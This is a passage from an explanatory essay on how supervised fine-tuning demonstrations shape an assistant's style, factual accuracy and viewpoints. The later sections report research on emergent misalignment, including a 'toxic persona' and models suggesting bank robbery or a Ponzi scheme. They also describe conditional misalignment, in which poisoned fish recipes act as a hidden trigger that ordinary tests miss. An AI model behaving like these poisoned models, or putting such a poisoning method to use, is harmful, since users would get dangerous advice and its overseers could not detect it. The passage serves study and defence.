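The most detailed measurements come from an experiment in which ChatGPT, not people, supplied the demonstrations. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) collected tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers from a sharing website, a research corpus and Discord. They fine-tuned open base models on this text, then compared these imitators' answers with ChatGPT's to the same prompts. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so they also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first. The columns for the imitators show how many tokens of ChatGPT text they were trained on.

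| Measure | Base model | Imitator, 20 million | Imitator, 150 million | Second ChatGPT answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Overlap with ChatGPT's words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
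| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation models picked up ChatGPT's confident tone almost immediately, but took longer to learn when to use a list. Some of the increase in vocabulary shared with ChatGPT came from staying on topic, which the base models often failed to do, rather than from copying its style. The imitation models also wrote less toxic text as they learned to decline the kinds of requests that ChatGPT declined.

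The imitation models did not acquire ChatGPT's knowledge. The 13-billion-parameter base model answered 20% of a set of factual questions correctly, the imitation model trained from it 15%, and ChatGPT 31%. Scores on coding and on a broad test of academic subjects didn't improve either. When the researchers instead trained the base model on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT, its score on the factual questions rose to 27%. Style may account for part of these differences, because the test counted only exact matches with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full paragraphs can lose marks even when its answer is right.

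About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal or better. Gudibande and colleagues were also impressed at first, but concluded that people without specialist knowledge or much time had mistaken confident, well-organised answers for correct ones. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explain how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Each answer has an introduction, a list and a closing summary, but the researchers judged the imitator's explanation completely inaccurate. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the workers'. The researchers had also removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, so the comparison left out one of the imitators' weakest subjects.

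All these demonstrations came from a single product with a very consistent style. A group of human demonstrators would vary more in how they write, so a model would probably copy their style less exactly.

### Length and openings in answers that people wrote

In SFT, a model learns when to stop from the demonstrations. Each training answer ends with a token that marks its end, and the model learns to predict that token as it does any other. If demonstrators write short answers, the model learns to stop early.

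*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for prompts the contractors wrote and 88 for customers' prompts. If, as a simplification, a model had the same chance of stopping after every token, that chance would have to be 2.6% to match the shorter mean and 1.1% to match the longer. The same team of contractors answered both kinds of prompt, so the difference in length probably reflects the tasks more than the writers. Both means are about double the medians given earlier because a few answers were very long.

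These figures describe the demonstrations OpenAI's model was trained to copy, but not how closely it copied them. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare the lengths of the SFT model's answers with those of demonstrations for similar prompts. The length of a finished assistant's answers is even weaker evidence about its demonstrators, because later training stages can lengthen answers if raters prefer long ones.

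In preliminary experiments for LIMA, Zhou and colleagues found that their habit of acknowledging the question before answering it generally improved the model's performance, but they give no figures. They suggest that it may help the model reason, much as asking it to think step by step does. Graders may also have simply liked the courtesy. The researchers changed other people's openings as well, replacing wikiHow's usual "This article", which would have trained the assistant to call its own answers articles, with "The following answer".

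### Does a consistent style make a better assistant?

Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, tested whether a model learns more from answers that resemble each other. They measured two kinds of consistency:

- **Linguistic form** covers sentence structure, punctuation, layout and small connecting words. One of their measures is the number of different words in an answer divided by the total number of words.
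- **Instructional surprisal** is how unexpected an answer's content is, given the prompt. They estimated it by how well another language model could predict the answer. When asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 reliably suggested merge sort or quick sort, while people's suggestions ranged as far as Stooge sort, a notoriously slow method.

A training set is consistent if these measurements vary little from one answer to the next. Li and colleagues prepared three sets of answers to the same prompts. People wrote the first set, GPT-3.5 produced the second by rewriting those answers while keeping their meaning, and GPT-3.5 wrote the third from scratch. The researchers then fine-tuned one base model on each set of coding answers and another on each set of general answers, which came from LIMA. In the table, a lower variation figure means a more consistent form.

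| Training answers | Variation in form, coding | Programming problems solved | Variation in form, general | Wins against GPT-4, general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by people | 24.2 | 26.6% | 20.5 | 1.9% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 8.2 | 29.8% | 18.4 | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5's own | 8.1 | 31.0% | 16.1 | 5.7% |

GPT-4 rated the three sets about equally helpful, so the gains probably didn't come from more helpful advice. In coding, rewriting people's answers gave nearly three-quarters of the improvement that came from replacing those answers altogether. A developer could therefore keep its experts' knowledge and have an editor, human or software, make the style consistent.

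However, GPT-3.5's versions are also more like a chatbot's answers than people's are, as well as more alike. Such text may be easier for another model to learn from, and it may score higher with the automated judge used for the general answers. Training on general answers by Llama 2 13B, a weaker model from the same family as the judge, gave a win rate of 6.2%, even though GPT-4 rated those answers less helpful and less correct than GPT-3.5's. The programming scores don't depend on a judge, and training on Llama 2 13B's consistent but often faulty programming answers gave 26.4%, no better than training on people's. A cleaner test would compare a set written by one person with a set written by ten people of equal skill.

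Li and colleagues also trained a program, SCAR, to pick out consistent examples from a mixed dataset. For each prompt, it learned to score GPT-3.5's own answer above the rewritten one, and the rewritten one above the person's. The main part of its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{(a,b)}\max\bigl(0,\ \alpha-R(x,y^{a})+R(x,y^{b})\bigr)$$

where R is the program's score for an answer to prompt x, y^a is the answer that should score higher, y^b is the other answer, and α is the lead that y^a should have. A pair counts only if both answers pass a quality threshold.

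When fine-tuned on 320,000 examples, OLMo 7B won 3.9% of comparisons with GPT-4. With 5,000 examples chosen by SCAR it won 5.6%, and with 2,500, less than 1% of the full set, it won 4.1%. For StarCoder, a programming model, cutting 13,000 examples to 2,500 raised the score from 37.9 to 40.1. The full-set models were their developers' released versions, so differences in training may explain part of the gains. When GPT-3.5 had written every answer in the dataset, SCAR did little better than other ways of choosing examples, presumably because the answers were already so alike.

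### Did "delve" come from African contractors?

In 2024 the investor Paul Graham complained on X about a business pitch that used the word "delve", which he associated with ChatGPT. Many Nigerians objected. Pulse Nigeria quotes one who said the word is common, especially in addresses to formal gatherings. That April, the journalist Alex Hern argued that companies such as OpenAI often outsource annotation to countries like Nigeria, where workers compare models' answers, and that those workers may have taught the models to favour Nigerian English. Willison (2024), who summarises the argument, calls it "a pretty solid theory".

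Hern's argument, as Willison describes it, is about preference comparisons, but people often retell it as a claim about contractors' own writing. An article quoted by ayjay (2025) in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* mentions another possible source, the Nigerian English in the web text used to train base models, in which case the habit would predate any contractor's work.

For the dialect theory to hold, the word must be more common in the contractors' English than elsewhere, the contractors must use or reward it in their work, and that work must be what changed the model. Researchers have tested parts of this.

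Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had suddenly become more common in medical abstracts and that ChatGPT overused. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in abstracts written by ChatGPT, compared with 0.3 times per million in the PubMed database of medical papers. They then searched a corpus of English from around the world and found that the 21 words were not especially common in any variety.

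This counts against the theory, but it is weaker evidence about "delve" itself than it seems, because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties and "delve" is rare. The word appears about once per million words in Wikipedia, and Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* counts 5,526 uses in PubMed in 2024, against 108,616 for "explore". A variety that used "delve" three times as often as Wikipedia would have about three examples in a million words, but a variety that used it at Wikipedia's rate would still have three or more about 8% of the time by chance.

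Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The participants showed no significant preference overall, but they tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

In a larger study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.2 base model with its assistant version. Both models continued nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The assistant used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, and the base model used it less than once. The researchers then recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between pairs of abstracts. After excluding careless participants, they found that the rest chose the version with more of the words the assistant overused 52.4% of the time.

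The researchers call this preference highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. Its reported figures imply a 95% range of about 49% to 56%, which includes 50%, or no preference. The study had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so it can't show that African raters like these words more than anyone else does. It also didn't test "delve", because the researchers had removed abstracts containing it and other notorious words.

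### Demonstrations or ratings?

Even a very slight preference among raters could have a large effect. If reinforcement learning reached its ideal endpoint, the assistant's distribution over answers would be

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where π_SFT is the SFT model's distribution, r is the reward model's score, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.1. With an illustrative β of 0.02, training would multiply the odds of the preferred wording by about 120.

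SFT trains the model to use a word about as often as the demonstrators do in similar text, so it doesn't amplify a preference in this way, though sampling at a low temperature can exaggerate a common choice. To account for the model's use of "delves", human demonstrators would therefore have to write it hundreds of times more often than medical researchers did. That seems unlikely, which makes ratings a better explanation than human-written demonstrations.

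An assistant could acquire an overused word from its raters and pass it to other assistants through the demonstrations it writes. Juzek and Ward set aside SFT as a cause of overused words in Llama because nobody had linked the two. But the models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT came to share far more of its words through SFT alone, and Meta was using mostly model-written data by 2024. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't show whether a word came from raters or demonstrations, because the assistant has been through both stages of training. A developer could find out by saving the model after each stage and counting the words in its answers.

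Work from 2026 has not settled whether annotators pass their style on to the model. A major annotation company closed its Nigerian operation between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, uses the closure to test for this influence. The study measures how far each model's pairs of adjacent words differ from those in Nigerian and American English. If Nigerian annotators had influenced the style, Llama should have moved away from Nigerian English, relative to American English, after the closure. But Meta also changed its base model and much of its training data between releases, so a shift in either direction could have other causes.

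*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines a different habit, the "Not X, but Y" construction. It says preference training is probably the decisive cause and marketing prose on the web is another, but it describes this as an inference. The study compared assistants with people, not with base models.

OpenAI has not disclosed who wrote or rated the answers used to train ChatGPT. The Kenyan workers in the 2023 Time report were labelling abusive text for the company, which wouldn't by itself teach a model to write "delve". So there is no proof that African contractors caused ChatGPT's habit of using the word, whether by writing answers or by rating them.

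### One voice or many

A uniform style gives the model less to learn, so a few examples in one agreed format may be enough to teach it. Users also know where in an answer to look for details such as a dose or a deadline. If the demonstrators' styles vary, the model will switch between them for no reason a user can see.

But the tests that favour uniformity don't measure its drawbacks. A programming test gives no extra credit for an unusual solution, and a single comparison with GPT-4 can't show that an assistant writes every love poem in the same way. SCAR selects for predictable content as well as predictable form, so it may discard original ideas along with odd layouts. Li and colleagues found that the answers SCAR selected repeated words somewhat more, although a measure of vocabulary that doesn't depend on length hardly changed.

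An assistant's uniform style is also bound to resemble the way some people already write. Olang, a Kenyan writer whose work readers took for a chatbot's, sees a resemblance in the balanced sentences and careful transitions. He traces his style to the schooling he shares with millions of others, and says that ChatGPT writes like him rather than the other way round. His account can't show how the resemblance arose, but it shows how a widely used assistant can make an existing way of writing look fake.

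Asking all demonstrators to write like an American technical manual avoids this resemblance but loses their own ways of writing. It may be better to standardise only what users rely on, such as units, warnings and the layout of instructions. The developer could also state the intended style in some prompts, for example by asking for a formal speech to a Nigerian audience. The model could then learn when each style is appropriate instead of blending them all, and users could ask for the one they want.

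## How do the writers' mistakes and knowledge carry over?

SFT trains the model on a demonstration's content, such as a dose, a date or a line of code, in the same way as its tone. The demonstrator may get that content wrong. Even a correct answer can cause problems if it contains a fact the base model never learned, though no reviewer would object to it. Some answers are harmful because the demonstrator meant harm or didn't care.

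### When the demonstrator is wrong

Researchers measure the effect of errors by putting a known share of wrong answers into a training set and testing the resulting model. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers about code, finance, health or law. The share of correct answers in a set was 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90%. A language model graded each fine-tuned model on 100 new questions in the same field. In finance, health and law, scores rose steeply as the correct share went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. In code, they rose more gradually. The researchers conclude that at least half the answers must be correct for a model to perform well consistently. Nearly all the fine-tuned models did worse than the original GPT-4o, which got 96% to 100% of the questions right.

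A developer with a working review process cares most about small shares of errors, and the paper contradicts itself about them. Ouyang and colleagues write in the abstract that performance degrades "dramatically" when 10% to 25% of the data is wrong, but in their results they call the effect insignificant. They also never trained a model on wholly correct answers (the point marked 100% in their graphs is GPT-4o as OpenAI released it), so they can't separate the harm done by the errors from the harm done by fine-tuning itself. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a vendor of training data, which gains if developers worry about errors.

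Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, give cleaner figures for school mathematics. They wrote a program to corrupt between 10% and 100% of about 6,900 solutions from GSM8K. Each training set had one kind of error, such as a miscalculation or a forgotten step. Some sets paired wrong working with a right final answer, or the reverse. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small base model, on each set and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.

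The model solved 43.6% of new problems when trained on correct solutions, and 13.8% on average when every solution was corrupted. Its score fell steadily, by about 3 points for each additional 10% of solutions corrupted. If the same rate holds when few solutions are corrupted, the roughly 2% of GSM8K's own problems that are faulty would lower the score by less than one point.

The researchers then gave every model reinforcement learning on the original problems, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy returned to about 60% whatever the share of corrupted solutions, and the model with the worst starting point finished only 1.8 points below the one that started from correct solutions. They also replaced the solutions with eight three-line sums that were all wrong, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, the model that started from these sums reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for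 the one that started from correct solutions and 35.0% for one with no SFT. Eight correct sums led to only 60.9%. It is hard to see why wrong sums would teach more than correct ones, so luck probably explains some of the difference. Still, the model evidently learned from the sums where to put its working and its answer, and the rest of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

That recovery depended on an answer key. A tenancy agreement or a letter to a patient has no answer key, so a demonstrator's mistake survives unless a rater or a rubric happens to penalise it. The test also used a single small model and errors made by a program, which are more uniform than people's.

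### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

Mistakes do less damage when writers make different ones, because sampling from the model at a low temperature can then remove them, as it did in the chess experiments.

Suppose that 60% of demonstrators give the same popular but false explanation of lift, that air going over the wing has to speed up to rejoin the air below. The model then learns this as the usual answer, and lowering the temperature makes it give the false explanation every time. Ordinary checks don't help much, because reviewers from the same background will probably accept the answer, and two people who write it independently will agree with each other. A screening test based on agreement with the researchers even favours candidates who hold the misconception if the researchers hold it too.

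*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports experiments on something close to a shared misconception, though with rewards in place of demonstrations. The researchers sampled 96 answers to a problem from a model, found the most common wrong one, and rewarded the model for giving it. Some Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the rewards were wrong in this way. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had learned the wrong answers. The misconceptions were the models' own, so the result doesn't show how either family would respond to people's misconceptions, but it does suggest that the same bad data can harm one base model much more than another.

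### Teaching a model to guess

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that even correct demonstrations can teach a model to make things up. In his example, reported by The Decoder, a training question asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the demonstration correctly answers *Solo*. This teaches the model to answer from what it knows if the base model learned about the film in pretraining, but to produce a title anyway if it didn't.

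The argument depends on how models generalise. SFT can lower the loss on this example by storing one fact about one film, or by making the model more likely to name a title when nothing in its training supports one. The second change carries over to other questions, including ones for which the model has no correct title to give. Conversely, a demonstrator who writes "I don't know" in response to a question the model can answer teaches it to withhold information.

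Two years earlier, Gao (2021) had similarly argued in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that a model becomes overconfident when it copies someone with more knowledge than it has, and underconfident when it copies someone with less. Neither problem is the demonstrators' fault because, as Schulman pointed out, they usually have no idea what knowledge the model has.

### Testing the argument

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in a controlled experiment with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They used short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company, and first had to decide which answers the model already knew.

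For each question they wrote ten different prompts, each with four sample questions and answers. With each prompt they took the model's most likely answer, at a temperature of 0, and 16 more at a temperature of 0.5. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

- **Highly known** (24%): the most likely answer was right with all ten prompts.
- **Maybe known** (23%): it was right with some of the prompts.
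- **Weakly known** (17%): it was never right, but at least one of the other samples was.
- **Unknown** (36%): none of the 170 answers was right.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size from each group and tested it on questions outside those sets, so it had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining. The middle columns of the table show accuracy on the whole test, first for a model stopped at its best point (usually after 5 to 10 passes) and then for one trained for 50 passes. The last column covers only highly known test questions.

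| Training questions | Best point | 50 passes | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After training for 50 passes on facts that were all true but unknown to it, the model gave wrong answers to nearly half the questions it had previously answered correctly with every prompt.

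Unknown facts took much longer to learn than known ones, and they did little harm until the model had learned them. In sets that mixed the two, Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula predicted test accuracy fairly well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the number of training questions, and the two N's are the numbers of known and unknown ones the model has learned to answer. If half the set consists of unknown facts, learning them all lowers the score by about 4 points. The damage also spread to kinds of question that didn't appear in training, where the formula fitted even better but the penalty was smaller (3.0 instead of 8.3).

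So the number of passes matters a lot. OpenAI trained its first InstructGPT models on its writers' demonstrations for 16 passes, many more than Gekhman and colleagues usually used. The two can't be compared directly, since OpenAI used a different model and most of its demonstrations didn't ask for obscure facts. But extra passes that improve an assistant's manner may also teach it to guess.

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on answers a few words long. Later research is consistent with their results, and some of it suggests how the errors spread. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that learning a new fact makes a model more likely to produce the names in that fact even where they are irrelevant.

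### Human answers and factual accuracy

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in long answers written by people. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 prompts from OpenAssistant, each with the volunteers' best answer, and had it write biographies of 183 people. An automated checker split each biography into separate claims and looked for evidence for each.

| Llama 2 70B | True claims | False claims | Accuracy |
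| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, prompted with five examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuned on people's answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Fine-tuned on its own answers | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.5% |
| Fine-tuned on its own answers to factual prompts and people's answers to the rest | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |

Training on people's answers doubled the number of false claims per biography. It also raised the number of true ones, because the model wrote more. Longer biographies have to include more obscure facts, so part of the fall in accuracy probably comes from length rather than from unfamiliar facts in the demonstrations. Training on the mixed set also produced shorter biographies than training on people's answers. On another set of factual prompts, the mixed set made almost no difference to accuracy (54.2%, compared with 54.4%), so the remedy is less dependable than it looks in the table.

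A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the effect better. Lin and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with relevant documents to consult. The documents raised the share of correct claims in a test from 39.1% to 55.4%. Yet a model fine-tuned on the biographies written with documents was slightly less accurate, scoring 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for one fine-tuned on those written from memory.

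In preference training the gap was far wider. When Lin and colleagues taught the model to prefer biographies written with access to documents over its own, its accuracy fell to 23.5%. When they taught it to prefer the more accurate of its own biographies, accuracy rose to 41.6%. A model wrote all the biographies in these experiments, so the results are evidence about the effect of a writer's knowledge more than the writer's identity.

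### Why a better expert can make a weaker model less truthful

An expert's advantage over a generalist is largely that they know more, but this also creates a risk. A kidney specialist who answers a question about dosing may cite a trial by name and give its result to one decimal place. If the model learned about the trial in pretraining, it learns from the demonstration how to use that knowledge. If it didn't, it mainly learns that good medical answers contain trial names and precise percentages, and it may make up both. In that case, a generalist who wrote "ask a pharmacist to check the dose" would have done less harm.

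The risk depends on the model as well as the writer. The same answer might be safe for training a large model but teach a small one to invent references, so a developer can't assume that demonstrations bought for one model will suit another. This isn't a reason to hire people who know less, because an expert can also explain reasoning that the model already gets right some of the time. Gekhman and colleagues got their best results by training on facts the model sometimes got right, rather than facts it always got right.

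When demonstrations contain facts the model lacks, the simplest remedy is to stop training early. A developer can also ask the model each question several times before training and remove demonstrations whose facts never appear in its replies. In tests by Gekhman and colleagues, removing unknown facts barely lowered accuracy and prevented most of its later decline. They report that the developers of Llama 3 also tried to keep fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining. Checking for unknown facts is harder with long answers, because someone has to split each one into claims and test them separately.

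Teaching the model to admit when it doesn't know something may be even better. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers for that half with "I don't know". The table shows the results on new questions, calculated from their data for training stopped at the best point.

| Answers to unknown training questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
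| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The true answer | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, but the model also declined to answer some questions it would have got right. That is probably a good trade for a medical assistant but not for a pub quiz. The benefit lasted, since accuracy on the questions the model answered was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

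An "I don't know" in a demonstration has to reflect gaps in the model's knowledge rather than the writer's. If a developer only tells writers to be modest, they will express uncertainty about whatever they don't know themselves. It would be better to give them the results of testing the model, so that a specialist can see which facts to explain and where to admit uncertainty.

### When the advice is harmful

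In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then sometimes advocated harming people when asked unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that the training data didn't have to be code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with deliberately wrong answers in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on the bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

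Their explanation is that the base model learned many characters in pretraining, some of them villains or satirists. Bad advice is more likely to come from such a character than from an honest adviser, so training on it strengthens the whole character, not just the tendency to give bad advice. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to what they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

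Studies disagree about how much bad data it takes.

| Study | Bad data | Share at which misbehaviour appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong answers on finance, health or law | Above 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong answers on code | None, up to 90% |

All four rows concern GPT-4o. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cautions that reported rates depend on the dataset, the model and the training set-up. The two teams also wrote different data and graded the answers differently. A 25% share of bad data is not a safe limit either, because Wang and colleagues could already see the toxic persona becoming more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the model's answers still looked normal.

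### How much does this resemble a contractor's errors?

These shares are far above the error rate of a carefully checked dataset such as GSM8K. The data also differs from most contractors' mistakes because a model wrote it under instructions to be wrong. A contractor who misremembers a dose while trying to help doesn't sound malicious.

Wang and colleagues tested errors that people had made naturally, including about 5,000 poor solutions to mathematics problems and 6,000 insecure functions from public code. When they stopped training before GPT-4o became noticeably incoherent, under 1% of its answers were misaligned. With more training it gave some odd and harmful replies, but good human data had nearly the same effect as bad. After training on ordinary Python functions, one model suggested urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance over a neighbour. The toxic persona was not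 very active in these models, and the researchers think something else caused the replies. The effect shrank when GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers before training, so their unfamiliar style may be part of the cause.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reached a similar result with web pages. They chose pages, many about villains and domination, that strongly activated the harmful features in three open models, and turned these pages into answers to prompts. Training on these answers mostly made the models incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, from a model that was also incoherent 32% of the time. When a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, misalignment reached 10.8% with 5% incoherence. Vetter and colleagues don't know of any case in which supervised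 fine-tuning on human-written data produced emergent misalignment.

This is reassuring about careless contractors, but web pages aren't demonstrations, and none of these studies had people write 6,000 pieces of subtly bad advice. A malicious demonstrator could also use a chatbot to write such advice. The models had all been through assistant training before the experiments, whereas developers normally train a base model on demonstrations. Wang and colleagues say human data might have a stronger effect on a model that hasn't had reinforcement learning first.

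A small share of bad answers can also do harm that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was normal. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, a model seemed well behaved on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. A hostile or reckless writer could have the same effect if a manager gives them all the prompts on one subject. Their bad answers might make up 2% of the training set but all of the answers on that subject, so a developer should test the assistant separately on each writer's subjects.

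### Correct the bad answers or delete them?

A reviewer who finds harmful demonstrations will usually want to delete them. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) compared deleting them with correcting them. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 6,850 bad medical answers and an equal number of harmless chats, and 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. He then selected some of the bad answers at random and either deleted them or had another model correct them.

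| Bad answers treated | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| Half | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad answers worked better than deleting half of them, even though correction reduced their share of the training set from 50% to only 37.5% and deletion reduced it to 33%. Correcting a given number of bad answers does leave a smaller share of them than deleting the same number, because the set stays the same size, but this can't fully explain the advantage of correction. The model apparently needs to see good medical answers as well as fewer bad ones. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding correct answers to new medical questions gave some of the benefit, with 23.1% misaligned.

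Correcting a quarter of the bad answers also improved the model's medical advice. On prompts held out of training, the model scored 12.9 points higher out of 100 than it did when those answers were deleted. Epifano is a single independent researcher who trained each version only three times, but he found the same advantage with a second model and with bad financial advice. This gives developers a reason to pay reviewers to rewrite dangerous answers rather than just reject them, if the reviewers know enough to write correct ones.

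## Whose viewpoints does the assistant pick up?

When a demonstration answers a question about the death penalty, the assistant may learn to repeat the view of the person who wrote it, or of whoever told that person what to write. A reviewer who knows medicine can correct a wrong dose, but a question like this has no agreed correct answer to check against.

### Who the writers were

OpenAI sent the contractors who worked on InstructGPT a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives these results:

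| Question | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%, and about 5% each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe |
| Age | 18 to 24, 26%; 25 to 34, 47%; 35 to 64, 26%; 65 or over, none |
| Highest education | High school 11%, undergraduate degree 53%, master's degree 37% |

The percentages apparently come from only 18 people who gave a nationality, four of them Filipino and three American. The whole team could have included anywhere from three to about 25 Americans, depending on the nationalities of those who didn't answer. The published results don't cover politics, religion or income, although these traits probably matter most for contested questions. They also don't show how many demonstrations each person wrote.

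Other projects drew on different people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the 21 labelers who answered a survey for OpenAI's earlier summarization project were more likely to be White and American. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 US crowdworkers whom Anthropic paid to provoke bad behaviour from its models. About 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks. Apparently about 115 answered Anthropic's survey, of whom 79% were White and 66% had a college degree, twice the national rate of 32.9%. In *LaMDA* (2022), Google reports that 77% of the American crowdworkers who labelled its chatbot's answers for safety had a degree, and 4% were 65 or over.

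The people in these three projects compared, attacked or labelled models' answers, so we can't infer from their backgrounds who writes demonstrations. But the recruiting methods were similar, and wherever the developer published education figures, most of the workers were graduates.

### How a viewpoint gets in

Most obviously, the assistant can pick up the opinions of the people who write its demonstrations. A demonstrator who answers a question about rent control may argue for one side, or present both sides but give one the better arguments. A writer's viewpoint can also affect an answer when the prompt doesn't ask for a viewpoint, for example when the writer decides who does the housework in a children's story.

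An assistant can also pick up viewpoints from written guidelines. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that OpenAI's researchers were aligning the model partly to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. One of those preferences seems to have shown up in the finished model. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately, then listed several possible outcomes. The researchers suspect that it hedges like this partly because they told labelers to reward humility. That instruction was for rating outputs, but a similar instruction to the people writing demonstrations could have a similar effect.

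Screening for agreement with the researchers can skew a team's viewpoints even if no question mentions politics. In a hypothetical pool, half the candidates share the researchers' outlook and agree with them on 90% of questions, while the other half agree on 80%. On a test like Meta's third, 81% of the first group and 23% of the second would pass, so 78% of the resulting team would share the researchers' outlook.

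The people who choose the prompts decide which subjects the assistant practises. OpenAI's paper notes that the company's customers were unrepresentative, since it had admitted them from a waiting list that began with its employees. This probably mattered less for the demonstrations than for later training. Customers supplied only 1,430 of the 12,725 prompts in the demonstration training set, and contractors wrote the rest, but customers supplied 80% of the prompts for comparisons and all of those for reinforcement learning.

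Preference training can strengthen a leaning the model already has, even if raters don't share it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measured how strongly Anthropic's models associated 76 occupations with men or women. The associations were stronger after reinforcement learning, but followed much the same pattern as in a model without it. When the researchers sampled the model without reinforcement learning at a temperature of about 0.6, its associations were similarly strong. The paper concluded that reinforcement learning had made the model more certain of whatever it already tended to say.

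### How many demonstrations ask for an opinion?

According to OpenAI's annotations, 8.6% of the SFT training prompts asked for opinionated content and 0.3% for a moral judgement. If those shares hold for the whole set, they amount to about 1,100 and 40 prompts. There were fewer distinct requests, because OpenAI often made several training examples from one instruction by changing the sample questions and answers that came with it. Some of the opinions may also have been harmless, such as a restaurant review.

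OpenAI had found a year earlier that an assistant may need very few examples to learn a stance, so the contractors' views could have spread despite these low figures.

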